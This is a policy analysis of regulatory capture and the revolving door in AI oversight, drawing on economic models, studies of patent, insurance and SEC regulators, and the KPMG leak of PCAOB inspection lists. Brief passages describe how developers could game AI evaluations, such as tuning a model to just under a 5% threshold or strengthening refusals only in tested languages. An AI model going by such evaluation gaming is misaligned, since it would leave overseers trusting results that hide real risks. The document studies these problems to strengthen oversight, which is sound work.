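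Because kL grows with L, an inspector faces the most temptation when a great deal depends on one report, for example when a single failed test would hold up a model on which a company has spent billions. The first conclusion in the published version of Laffont and Tirole's paper (1991) is that organisations respond to possible capture by reducing what interest groups have at stake. Cooling-off periods are mainly an attempt to lower k, while second inspections raise s by making concealment riskier.

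A company can influence an inspector without an explicit deal. Laffont and Tirole thought the hope of a future job was a more pervasive means of influence than bribes. They also listed friendships, campaign money that works through politicians, and a company's willingness not to criticise the agency in public. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a company that faces repeated regulatory decisions while the experts who inspect it change. Such a company could build a reputation for hiring lenient inspectors. Later inspectors would see where their predecessors went, so the company wouldn't have to promise them anything.

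In Laffont and Tirole's solution, Congress anticipates that the agency and the company might collude. It pays the agency for evidence that damages the company and gives the company weaker incentives to cut costs, which reduces the profit at stake. This prevents collusion, but the threat of it still harms the public by making regulation less efficient. A lack of known scandals is therefore weak evidence that capture does no harm.

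Two assumptions in Laffont and Tirole's model fit AI poorly. First, they assume that an agency can hide evidence but cannot distort it. A finding about an AI system is often a judgement, such as whether testers tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, and an inspector can soften a judgement without hiding any documents. Second, they fix the chance of finding evidence, as if the agency's budget alone decided it. An expert would then find no more than a novice, which leaves out the main reason for hiring from industry.

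### When skill pays

An inspector who wants a job in industry may improve her chances by doing her current job well. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gives two reasons. The skills she builds to impress a future employer may also make her a better regulator, and she may regulate more aggressively to show the company what she can do. Che also argues that even the prospect of a corrupt deal can help the public. An official who hopes to be paid for her silence must first find something the company wants hidden, so she looks harder, and the deal sometimes falls through.

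Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014) describes a related incentive in banking, where officials may favour sophisticated rules because banks value people who understand them, though such rules are not always good. Zheng's *The revolving door* notes that many studies either find no conclusive capture effect or find that the prospect of industry jobs goes with more aggressive regulation.

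For AI, the signalling argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A government tester who finds a new way past a model's safeguards demonstrates the skill that a developer's own safety team needs. If she then recommends that the company postpone its launch for three months, she shows little more skill and may annoy the people who would hire her. The prospect of a job could therefore make her search thoroughly for problems but hesitate to recommend action on them.

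In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) studied who becomes a regulator in the first place. Regulators in their model never hide a breach, but some are more likely than others to discover one. Workers also get some benefit besides pay from being regulators, such as a sense of public service.

One of their numerical examples shows why the agency may still end up with the less skilled people. Highly skilled workers succeed at a task two-thirds of the time and less skilled workers one-third of the time. A successful project earns a bank 300, so competing banks pay the two groups 200 and 100 on average. If everyone values working as a regulator at an extra 50, an agency can hire them for 150 and 50. A highly skilled worker then costs the agency three times as much but finds only twice as many breaches. An agency that wants the most findings for its money hires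 less skilled workers first, and highly skilled ones only when those run out.

Bond and Glode acknowledge that this result holds only if less skilled workers can to some extent replace more skilled ones. That may be a poor assumption for frontier models, where five ordinary testers may never find what one excellent tester would.

In another version of the model, young regulators learn on the job, and those who become highly skilled leave for banks. Closing the revolving door would then make young regulators more expensive to hire, because the chance to leave is part of what attracts them. During a financial boom, the agency loses its best people and misconduct rises. If the AI industry works in the same way, its current boom is weakening its overseers just as they have more to inspect.

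The argument also extends to people who move from industry into government. Someone who has grown rich in industry, perhaps a researcher who sold her stock in a successful AI developer, gives up relatively little by taking a lower salary, so she may finish her career in public service. The promise of another well-paid job would probably tempt her less than it would a younger colleague, which in Laffont and Tirole's terms means a lower k.

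### Finding more and reporting less

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much dishonesty greater skill could offset. If an outsider detects 30% of a developer's breaches and reports 95% of those, the overseer learns of 28.5% of all breaches. If a recruit from industry detects 60%, the overseer learns of more breaches from her than from the outsider as long as she reports over 47.5% of what she finds (28.5 ÷ 60). Even if she hid half of her findings, the overseer would still learn of 30% of all breaches.

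The answer depends heavily on how much better she is at finding breaches. If she found 40% of them instead of 60%, she would have to report more than 71% of those she found to beat the outsider.

Counting every breach equally also makes a corruptible recruit look better than she is, because the collusion condition implies that she would hide the breaches that matter most to the company. Suppose reporting is worth $500,000 to her and k is again 0.02. She reports any breach that would cost the company up to $25 million and hides anything bigger. Suppose also that the company commits 100 breaches, 90 that would cost it $5 million each and 10 that would cost it $100 million each. If she detects both kinds equally well, she finds 54 small breaches and 6 large ones, and reports only the small ones. Her reporting rate is 90%, far above the threshold. The outsider reports about 26 small breaches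 and 3 large ones. The recruit reports almost twice as many breaches in total, but an overseer worried about severe risks should prefer the outsider.

Counting false alarms might still favour the recruit, since somebody who knows how a developer works is less likely to mistake an odd but harmless practice for a breach. The developer may also take more care if it expects an expert inspector, and less if it expects a friendly one.

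### Cultural capture and blind spots

Cultural capture can change what the recruit thinks without her choosing it, whereas in the cases so far she knew what she had found and chose whether to report it. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how officials become more likely to accept a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social networks.

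The evidence he cites for these tendencies comes mostly from experiments on people in general. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the platoons had been formed at random. In another experiment, researchers gave some players "star" status after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. None of these people were regulators, and a habit that shows up in a small money game might be weaker in an agency with lawyers and written records.

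Kwak's examples from regulation are closer to the subject, though they are anecdotes. When staff of the new US consumer finance bureau visited a large bank in 2010, a bank executive introduced himself to someone he thought was from the bureau. The person, who worked for the bank's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." An employee of the agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling said that almost all its inspectors in one Louisiana office had worked for oil companies on the same platforms.

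Status and complexity can reinforce each other. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own internal models to calculate how much capital they needed. Kwak points out that regulators who could not follow the mathematics of such models had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and a new theory that famous economists supported. An AI overseer faces a similar choice when a developer proposes using its own tests to judge whether its model is safe.

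Kwak acknowledges that bank regulators may have sincerely and reasonably believed that freer markets were good for the public, and that a bad outcome does not show that a decision was bad when they made it. In a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that cultural capture is hard to identify in data because every regulatory decision has several possible causes. The case for taking it seriously rests on its plausibility and on the risk of guarding only against bribes.

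He expects cultural capture to matter most where officials resemble the industry's representatives and know them socially, where the industry has prestige and a purpose that officials can share, and where the issues are technically complex. AI oversight fits this description closely. Wei and colleagues count cultural capture among the ways industry can influence AI policy, but they suggest no specific remedy and call for more research.

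Group identity can also make an official tougher. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom probably joined because they wanted to protect the environment. A safety researcher who leaves an AI company for government may well have a similar motive. She may be tough on her old employer but still share its view of which dangers are worth testing for. If her former team spent years on biological weapons, she might examine that work rigorously and never think to ask how the model affects people who depend on it for companionship.

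A recruit can bring a blind spot without having made any deal with the company. Kwak quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Baxter on a bias in which "different views are not even perceived". In Laffont and Tirole's model, an inspector with such a bias would have no evidence to hide. She would truthfully say she had found nothing, so neither a larger reward for reporting nor a ban on later jobs would help. Che's ambitious regulator would have the same problem, since trying harder at the usual tests does not reveal that a test is missing. Kwak adds that a merely self-interested official would switch sides for a better offer, whereas someone who absorbed an idea partly because of its prestige may not be able to tell where her opinion came from.

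Shared blind spots also limit what an overseer gains by hiring more recruits from the same place. Suppose two inspectors each detect 60% of breaches. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 40% of 40%, or 16%. If they trained in the same laboratory and overlook the same breaches, they still miss 40%. An outsider who detects only 30% of breaches would then be a more useful second hire if her mistakes were unrelated to the first inspector's, because together they would miss 28%.

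## Are regulators with industry ties more lenient? Evidence from other industries

In theory, the revolving door could make regulators either more lenient or tougher, and for decades most people who argued about it had only anecdotes. Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* describes how researchers have since begun to use data on who moves and how the moves affect regulation.

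Most of the good data are about regulators who leave for industry, whereas the argument about AI overseers is largely about people hired from industry. Evidence about one group can't replace evidence about the other, because hoping for a job in an industry is a different influence from sharing its outlook after working there.

### Coming from industry

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three distinct forms of capture. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with the problems that homes had in meeting standards, and some were not tough about enforcement. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted the other two forms, but having held one in the past did not.

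However, neither the inspectors' attitudes nor their careers explained much about how strictly they enforced the rules. An inspector may think nursing homes are treated unfairly and still report a blocked fire exit. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's history, and they called restrictions on hiring from the industry a flawed policy. Their finding may be less reassuring for AI, where standards are unsettled and an inspector's attitude can affect the result more.

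Trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) provide a second test. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) examined civil cases about false accounting. They could trace the lawyer's earlier career in 195 lawyer-case pairings. The lawyer had come from a private law firm in 141 of these and from elsewhere, such as law school, in 54. The two groups did not differ in the damages they won or in how often a criminal case ran alongside theirs or they charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers from firms that regularly defended clients against the SEC were no more lenient either.

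These numbers are too small to rule out a sizeable difference. If an outcome occurs in about half of all cases, a comparison of 141 with 54 has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 22 percentage points or more. The lawyers also came from firms that represent many clients, a looser tie than several years at one AI developer.

Many insurance regulators used to work in the industry, but research has shown little about how this affects their oversight. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, traced the careers of 271 people who headed US state insurance departments between 2000 and 2018, and found that 34% had worked in insurance before. She studied their later jobs, and used their earlier ones only as a control. Grace and Phillips (2008), in *Regulator performance, regulatory environment and outcomes*, compared commissioners' past and future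 jobs with car insurance prices from 1985 to 2002. Overall, they found no sign that drivers paid significantly different prices in states where the commissioner had to approve them. But they found some evidence that commissioners who called themselves consumer advocates lowered prices, which suggests that a regulator's outlook can affect prices even when her job history doesn't.

Industry ties may matter more among an agency's senior officials than among its inspectors. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call the research on SEC staff inconclusive and describe the role of senior officials as an unexplored risk. According to a summary of their argument in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), the heads of SEC divisions may expose the agency to cultural bias. An agency has only a few such officials at any time, so this idea would be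 hard to test statistically.

Some evidence suggests that industry experience makes regulators' attitudes more lenient, but these studies provide no evidence that it affects their decisions in the same way. The samples are so small that a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Lenient on the way out

The most convincing evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether inventions deserve patents. Most examiners join straight from university, so the evidence doesn't cover people hired from industry, but many leave for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. An examiner typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney may start on as much as $160,000.

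In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and the examiners to the firms that later hired them. Examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for their future employers than for other firms. The average grant rate was 63%.

A simple comparison could be misleading, because generous examiners might be more likely to leave, and good law firms might both win more patents and hire more examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore compared each examiner's decisions about her future employer with her decisions about other firms, and adjusted for how well each firm did with other examiners. This produced the lower figure of 8.5 points. Examiners also could not pick easy applications from a favoured firm, because the office assigns applications more or less at random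 within narrow technical units.

Examiners were also more generous to firms that never hired them. Firms in the same ZIP code as an examiner's eventual employer had a grant rate about 5 percentage points higher, which suggests that she favoured places where she might want to work. An examiner who admires a particular firm's work might both approve its applications and later apply for a job there, but that would not explain her generosity to nearby firms. The favour to future employers was largest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed did not.

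The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also appear to have been of lower quality. Other patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than would otherwise be expected. If the future employers had just filed better applications, their patents should have been cited more often. Together, these tests are good evidence that examiners lowered their standards. They can't show that anyone struck a bargain because, as Tabakovic and Wollmann note, a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

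The effect on the whole patent system is probably small. Examiners who later joined law firms handled only 7% of the applications, and most of those presumably came from firms that did not go on to hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn that banning examiners from later taking such jobs could discourage talented people from joining the patent office, and they note that the hope of such a job may make examiners work harder.

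Insurance commissioners have more power than patent examiners, and 37% of the commissioners in Tenekedjieva's data later worked in the industry. A commissioner's staff examine insurers' finances to check that they can pay claims. States should examine each insurer at least once every five years, but the commissioner can order an exam earlier and decides what the insurer must do afterwards. Commissioners who later joined the industry oversaw about 9% fewer exams a year than others in the same state, or 6% fewer using a different statistical method.

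Commissioners who later joined the industry may have ordered fewer exams because they understood insurance well enough to know which companies didn't need them. Tenekedjieva tested this by looking at early exams, which an expert should order when an insurer's finances worsen. These commissioners were 14% less likely to order one in a given year, and they responded less to weak capital. Their exams were 7% less likely to make an insurer correct its accounts, and 10% less likely when the insurer was large enough to be a plausible employer. The estimate for large insurers has stronger statistical support than the overall one. These commissioners also suspended fewer insurers' licences, so they weren't making up for lenient exams with harsher penalties.

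This evidence is strong, but commissioners were not assigned to states at random. A governor friendly to the industry might appoint a commissioner who believes in lenient regulation and whom insurers later want to hire. Tenekedjieva tried to separate this explanation from the lure of a job by studying 14 changes to state laws on what officials may do after leaving office, 13 of which made the rules stricter. If leniency came only from commissioners' beliefs, stricter rules about later jobs should not have changed it.

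After the rules tightened, the number of exams completed by commissioners bound for industry rose by 8.9 a year relative to other commissioners, which more than closed the gap. Tenekedjieva reads this as evidence that incentives matter. But the same estimates imply that the industry-bound group did only about 3.6 more exams a year than before, while the other commissioners did 5.3 fewer. Stricter rules for officials' later jobs don't obviously explain why commissioners who never joined the industry would do less work. The laws may also have changed which commissioners went into insurance, although she partly addresses this by plotting results for those she predicted would do so.

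She also acknowledges that nobody knows the right number of exams, so fewer exams are not necessarily worse for the public. Her best evidence of harm comes from the 2008 financial crisis, when life insurers overstated the value of their bonds. They overstated it more in states where commissioners who later joined the industry had been in charge, although this comparison covers only about 40 states. Her estimate that consumers may overpay by up to $27 billion a year is much rougher. It rests partly on the 37% fall in an insurer's sales after a forced correction, but many of the lost customers may have bought similar insurance elsewhere.

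Grace and Phillips found that car insurance prices were only mildly higher under commissioners who later joined the industry. Prices were also higher under elected commissioners and under those who later sought higher office. Career concerns may therefore influence even commissioners who never want an industry job.

### Skilled, tough, or soft on one company

Credit-rating analysts are closer to private AI auditors than to government officials. They work for agencies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them, and that these ratings became less informative when compared with market measures of credit quality. It found no inflation in the same analysts' ratings of other companies. Tabakovic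 and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings.

That contrast between companies makes it unlikely that analysts were simply generous to every company they rated. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that an analyst knew something good about her future employer. The comparison with market measures helps test that possibility, because better information should have made her ratings more informative.

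Investment banks also hire many analysts. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) tested the common belief that these analysts give optimistic ratings in the hope of a job. According to ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector*, she found that analysts who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers. She took later corrections to a rating as a sign that the analyst had been wrong. Yet Tenekedjieva notes that Kempf, too, found that analysts were softer on their own future employers. An analyst can apparently judge companies more accurately than her peers overall and still be biased towards a future employer.

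SEC lawyers who left for private practice seem to have been no more lenient than their colleagues, and some seem to have been tougher. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers through 284 cases between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of the lawyers later joined law firms. As a group, those who left were much like their colleagues, except that they won larger damages in cases that involved damages. The difference was clearer among those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers whose new firms were in the middle of the range for this specialisation, those whose firms were in the upper quarter had won 28% higher damages, and their cases were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

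These lawyers may have worked harder to impress future employers, or specialist firms may have hired the best prosecutors. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education and experience, and modelled each lawyer's likelihood of leaving, but the results changed little. They add that the explanation need not matter for policy, since the SEC gets tougher enforcement either way. But it does matter when considering a ban on SEC lawyers joining these firms, because a ban would reduce effort only if the hope of a job had been driving it.

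The study also found two possible signs of favouritism. Lawyers in the SEC's Washington office who later joined specialist firms were less likely to have a criminal case running alongside theirs, and damages were lower when the defending law firms employed many former SEC lawyers. Each pattern appeared in only one of the three outcomes, so chance could explain it.

A larger gap is that the study begins only after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to help a company could do more by never bringing the case, and the SEC doesn't release data on investigations that end without charges. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), describes this as a limitation. The study's measures of incentives and oversight are also open to debate, and Hayes (2015) examines both in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*.

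Research on bank supervisors has also found little sign of capture. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied job moves between US bank regulators and the private sector. Tenekedjieva counts it as evidence that officials with industry prospects become stricter. Tabakovic and Wollmann more cautiously describe such research as comparing states or periods and tending not to find capture. Such comparisons could easily miss an examiner who favours a single bank.

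### What companies get when they hire a regulator

An official who hopes for a job at a company may become more expert or merely more agreeable, depending on what companies want from her. Evidence about what happens after companies hire regulators can therefore help explain how regulators act while still in office.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied financial companies that appointed former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. Share prices rose an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day of the announcement, so investors valued the hires. In the following quarter, the companies' measured risk fell and their risk-management activity increased. The change was largest when the new executive came from an agency that directly monitors financial risk, and it did not appear at unregulated companies.

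This fits the view that companies hired former regulators for their expertise. But a company that has already decided to become safer may hire a former regulator to help, in which case some of the improvement is due to that decision. The study also doesn't measure how the new executives treated the industry while in office, so it cannot show that they were strict.

Former regulators' contacts seem to matter in some cases. More than half of the former insurance commissioners whose industry jobs Tenekedjieva could classify had gone into government relations. Emery and Faccio found in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* that companies appoint more former regulators when regulation increases. Companies more prone to cheating received fewer fines after these hires, but other companies on average did not. Badly run companies may hire former regulators to avoid penalties,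 while well-run ones may want their knowledge of the rules.

### Why the results differ

Tenekedjieva suggests that insurance commissioners look worse than other financial regulators because states regulate insurance and tend to be more lenient than the federal government, which regulates most of the rest of finance. That can't be the whole explanation, since the patent office is a federal agency. The jobs also differ in how much freedom they give a regulator, how soon others can see her mistakes, and what her next employer would gain from her leniency. The entries below are partly judgement, because none of the studies was designed to compare these conditions.

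| Regulator | Freedom to be lenient | When mistakes come to light | What the next employer gains from leniency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Large; supervisors mostly wave decisions through | Years later, if at all | More patents for its clients | More lenient |
| Insurance commissioner | Large; decides when to examine and what to demand | Often only when an insurer is in trouble | Fewer exams and forced corrections | More lenient |
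| Rating analyst | Moderate; ratings involve judgement | When markets or later ratings disagree | A better rating, if the analyst rates it | Lenient to the future employer, but in one study more accurate overall |
| SEC trial lawyer | Smaller once the SEC has filed charges | Fairly soon, because the case is public | Usually nothing, unless it is defending that case | Tougher or no different |

Tenekedjieva's results give some support to the idea that discretion matters. An exam held soon after the previous one is more clearly the commissioner's own choice. Commissioners who later went to work in the industry were 4.1 percentage points less likely than other commissioners to force a correction in exams held within four years of the previous one, 9.6 points less likely within three years and 16.6 points less likely within two. The two-year figure comes from only 503 exams, so its exact size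 is uncertain.

The most important difference may be who employs the regulator next. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC doesn't pay its clients' penalties, and a tough SEC brings it more business. An SEC lawyer can therefore impress the firm by winning cases against other firms' clients. An insurer has much less reason to admire a commissioner who forces it to correct its own accounts.

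The studies also measure somewhat different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for favours to a particular future employer and found them. deHaan and colleagues mostly measured how tough a lawyer was on everyone, and none of their lawyers joined a firm that had opposed them in a case. A lawyer could be tough in general and still go easy on the firm she wanted to join, as the rating analysts did, and deHaan and colleagues would have had little chance of detecting it.

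Most later research also defines the revolving door by who left, so a regulator who spends years trying to please an industry but never gets an offer counts as an ordinary regulator. If there are many such people, comparing leavers with stayers understates how much the hope of a job affects conduct. In the nursing-home study, inspectors who hoped for industry jobs were more sympathetic to the industry, but tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency.

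### What might carry over to AI

Favouritism towards a future employer is probably the finding that matters most for AI. A patent examiner who wants to join one law firm has no reason to favour most of the other firms whose applications she sees, but an AI inspector may deal with only five or six frontier developers, any of which could hire her. Leniency that affects a small share of patent decisions could therefore affect most of an AI overseer's work. Patent examiners were also more generous to firms near their eventual employers, which suggests that people favour companies where they only might work.

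The current job market is also unfavourable, because patent examiners favoured future employers most when private firms were hiring heavily, and AI developers now compete hard for people who can test models.

An inspector who hopes to work for one developer could instead be harsh on its rivals. Tenekedjieva considered this because earlier research had found it among stock analysts, but she saw no sign of it among insurance commissioners. It may be more likely in AI, where delaying one company's model directly helps a few competitors.

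Different parts of AI oversight resemble different jobs in these studies. Testing a released model's safeguards is somewhat like rating debt, since outside researchers may soon find what the official tester missed. Checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework is more like examining an insurer, because it depends heavily on judgement and few outsiders can see the evidence. The CAISI assessments that the US government has not published are harder to check than a rating or a court case, even when the work is technical.

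The older studies justify much less confidence about regulators hired from AI companies. They don't support assuming that a former employee is lenient or that her background is harmless. None of them followed inspectors who left companies and then wrote an agency's first methods for inspecting those companies. The nursing-home inspectors and SEC lawyers applied existing standards, so these studies would have missed any effect of hiring from industry before the methods are written.

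None of these studies covers AI overseers, who make so few decisions that the same methods would be hard to apply. Suppose two groups of inspectors approved 63% and 71.5% of cases, the same gap as the lower estimate for patent examiners. A researcher would need about 470 decisions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, even if cases were assigned at random. An institute that tested 20 models a year would take about 47 years to produce those 940 decisions.

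An experiment could get an answer sooner. A government institute could give the same test results and company documents to inspectors with and without industry backgrounds, and ask each separately whether the developer had met its commitments. Researchers could also plant problems in the files to see which group noticed more of them. The experiment would reveal differences in skill and outlook, but not how inspectors act when a company that could hire them might remember their decisions.

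## How inside knowledge helps a company prepare for an audit

Even if an inspector was fair in office, once she leaves for industry her new employer can learn from her what inspectors look at, how they choose it and how long they keep trying.

That knowledge can make an audit misleading. The former inspector tells the company what her old colleagues are likely to examine, and the company improves those areas. The overseer then treats them as representative of the rest, which hasn't changed.

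Suppose a developer has made 200 safety commitments and is breaking 60 of them. An overseer that checks 20 at random will find about six breaches and can conclude that the developer breaks roughly 30% of its commitments. If the developer knows which 20 the overseer will check, it can fix those six or so breaches and get a perfect result while still breaking about 54 commitments. Vaguer information helps less. If the developer knows only that the 20 will come from a particular list of 40, it has to fix about 12 breaches to be sure of a perfect result, and if it knows nothing about the selection, it has to fix all 60.

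Other kinds of inside knowledge can mislead an overseer too, as these hypothetical examples show.

| What the company learns | What it can do | How this misleads the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities: this year's inspection is mostly about biological weapons | Move staff to that area from cybersecurity | The company's strongest area looks typical |
| Sampling: which files or model versions inspectors will examine | Repair only those | The sample no longer represents the rest |
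| Thresholds: a model fails if it helps with more than 5% of dangerous requests | Adjust the model until it helps with 4.9% | A narrow pass looks like a safe one |
| Staff: who will inspect, and what usually satisfies her | Rehearse the answers she likes | She judges the presentation more than the practice |

### Preparation, gaming and misuse

A lot of preparation is good for the public. A company that reads a published standard, hires a former inspector to explain it and runs a mock audit of every department will probably become safer, which is partly why overseers announce what they expect. The finding that financial companies became less risky after appointing former regulators is consistent with this kind of preparation.

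Preparation turns into gaming when a company improves only what the overseer will measure. A company can do this without breaking any rule or using secret information. For example, a developer might notice from public reports that a government institute tests models only in English, and then strengthen its model's refusals only in English.

Whether a company misuses confidential information depends on how it learned the information, regardless of what it does with it. A former inspector who reveals an unpublished test plan breaks her duty of confidentiality even if the company responds by fixing the problem the plan was meant to detect everywhere it occurs.

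The hardest cases involve what people remember. An inspector who joins a company may fairly use her general sense of good practice there, but clearly not a list of next month's targets. But she may also remember that her old team rarely spends more than two weeks on a model. She could tell her new employer that without taking a document, and the employer could plan around it.

### The KPMG case

The best-documented example comes from accounting. Private firms audit the accounts of public companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the SEC oversees, inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year. The PCAOB doesn't reveal which audits it will inspect until shortly beforehand, so that firms can't do extra work or alter their files, according to *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud* by the U.S. Attorney's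 Office, Southern District of New York.

KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, was doing badly in these inspections. In the 2013 round, inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts the firm admitted. KPMG made improving its results a priority, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB associate director who had worked on the team that inspected KPMG.

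Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied confidential files to a personal hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing the audits. On his first day at KPMG, in May 2015, partners asked him about the inspections over lunch. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran the firm's audit quality work, asked whether a particular bank was on the list. The next day, according to Sweet, Middendorf told him to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". The PCAOB had told KPMG about less than half of the audits on the list, but within days Middendorf and Thomas Whittle, the partner in charge of inspections, had all of it.

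The 2015 list came too late to be much use, because KPMG had already locked the files for all but two of the audits. Nobody appears to have changed any files that year. But Sweet told some audit teams why the PCAOB had chosen their audits, which helped them prepare their answers. He also passed the PCAOB's selection criteria to a consultant whom KPMG was paying to predict the 2016 inspections.

In August 2015 KPMG hired Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspections leader who had sent him confidential documents before she left. Holder had a friend at the PCAOB, Jeffrey Wada, who had just missed a promotion. On 28 March 2016 he called her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection.

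This time KPMG could act on the information. It had already issued its reports on these audits, but professional standards gave it 45 days to put the final files together. Over the next few weeks, Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files for seven banks on the list and suggested changes to the audit teams. David Britt, who co-led the firm's banking group, hid the purpose of the reviews by telling the teams that they were part of routine work on all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

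KPMG's results improved sharply. Inspectors had often criticised how it audited banks' loan-loss allowances, the money banks set aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. In 2016 they made no comments about the general part of these allowances. The PCAOB even picked out two audits as successes worth studying, and Sweet had reviewed the files for both. Whittle worried that without another leak the old deficiencies would return and be hard to explain.

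After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found problems with the loan-loss work in six. If each of the seven audits KPMG had been warned about had also had a 60% chance of failing, the chance of all seven passing would have been about one in 600 (0.4 to the seventh power). The comparison is imperfect because inspectors who knew about the leak may have been stricter with the replacements, and the seven banks were already getting extra attention from the monitoring programme. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that good inspection results no longer reflected the quality of the firm's other work. Improving the files also did little for investors, because KPMG had already given its opinions on the accounts.

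Wada leaked a preliminary list in January 2017 and, in February, what Holder understood to be the final list of 47 audits. Wada called it the "grocery list", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. He had also sent Holder his résumé and asked for help getting a job at KPMG. The audits were still under way, so KPMG could have improved them as well as the paperwork. That would have been better for the investors concerned, but the sample would have been just as misleading. Sweet warned one partner that her audit was on the list. The partner became suspicious and reported it, and KPMG told the PCAOB before anyone had changed the relevant files.

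KPMG's conduct ranged from ordinary preparation to theft. The monitoring programme and the hiring of people who understood inspections were legitimate. Using a model to predict which audits to improve before inspection would have been gaming even if the consultant had used only public data. Sweet's knowledge was also useful for winning business. In 2016 he gave a colleague confidential PCAOB comments on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win a different Spanish bank as a client. An AI inspector who has seen several developers' unreleased models would likewise know much that a competitor would want to know.

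### Penalties and reversals

KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in June 2019, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams. KPMG auditors had shared answers, and some had changed the number in the exam's web link that set the pass mark. Some passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct. The firm agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. It also cut the time for locking files from 45 days to two business days, which makes a leaked list much less useful once an audit is over.

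Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018, and the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018), released at the same time, described the scheme as "literally stealing the exam". Sweet, Holder, Britt and Whittle pleaded guilty. In March 2019 a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the United States. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free while they appealed.

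The criminal cases then failed on a point of law. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In December 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New York, ruled in an unrelated case that a health agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property. On 31 July 2023, in a filing on the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement* form, prosecutors conceded that the PCAOB's lists weren't property either, because they had value only for regulating. The court sent the case back for dismissal on 5 December 2023, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. By March 2024 the government had dropped the charges against Middendorf and Wada, and the trial judge had thrown out the other four convictions, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had already served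 eight months in prison.

These rulings didn't change the facts KPMG had admitted, and the SEC's sanctions had a different legal basis. *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021), for example, barred Whittle from practising before the SEC because he had broken integrity rules and helped Sweet break confidentiality rules.

An AI overseer in the United States therefore can't rely on the wire fraud law if someone leaks its test plans. It would need other statutes, or confidentiality duties that it can enforce after an employee leaves. Professional discipline would help less than it did in accounting, because AI researchers don't need a licence to work.

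### What it is worth to know an AI test

Developers usually know which model a government institute will test, because they hand it over under voluntary agreements. Inside knowledge is useful when it covers the questions, the pass mark or how hard the testers will try. Two disputes about public AI tests give some idea of how much a company can gain from access to a test. Neither involved a government audit, and in both the companies got their access from the people who ran the test.

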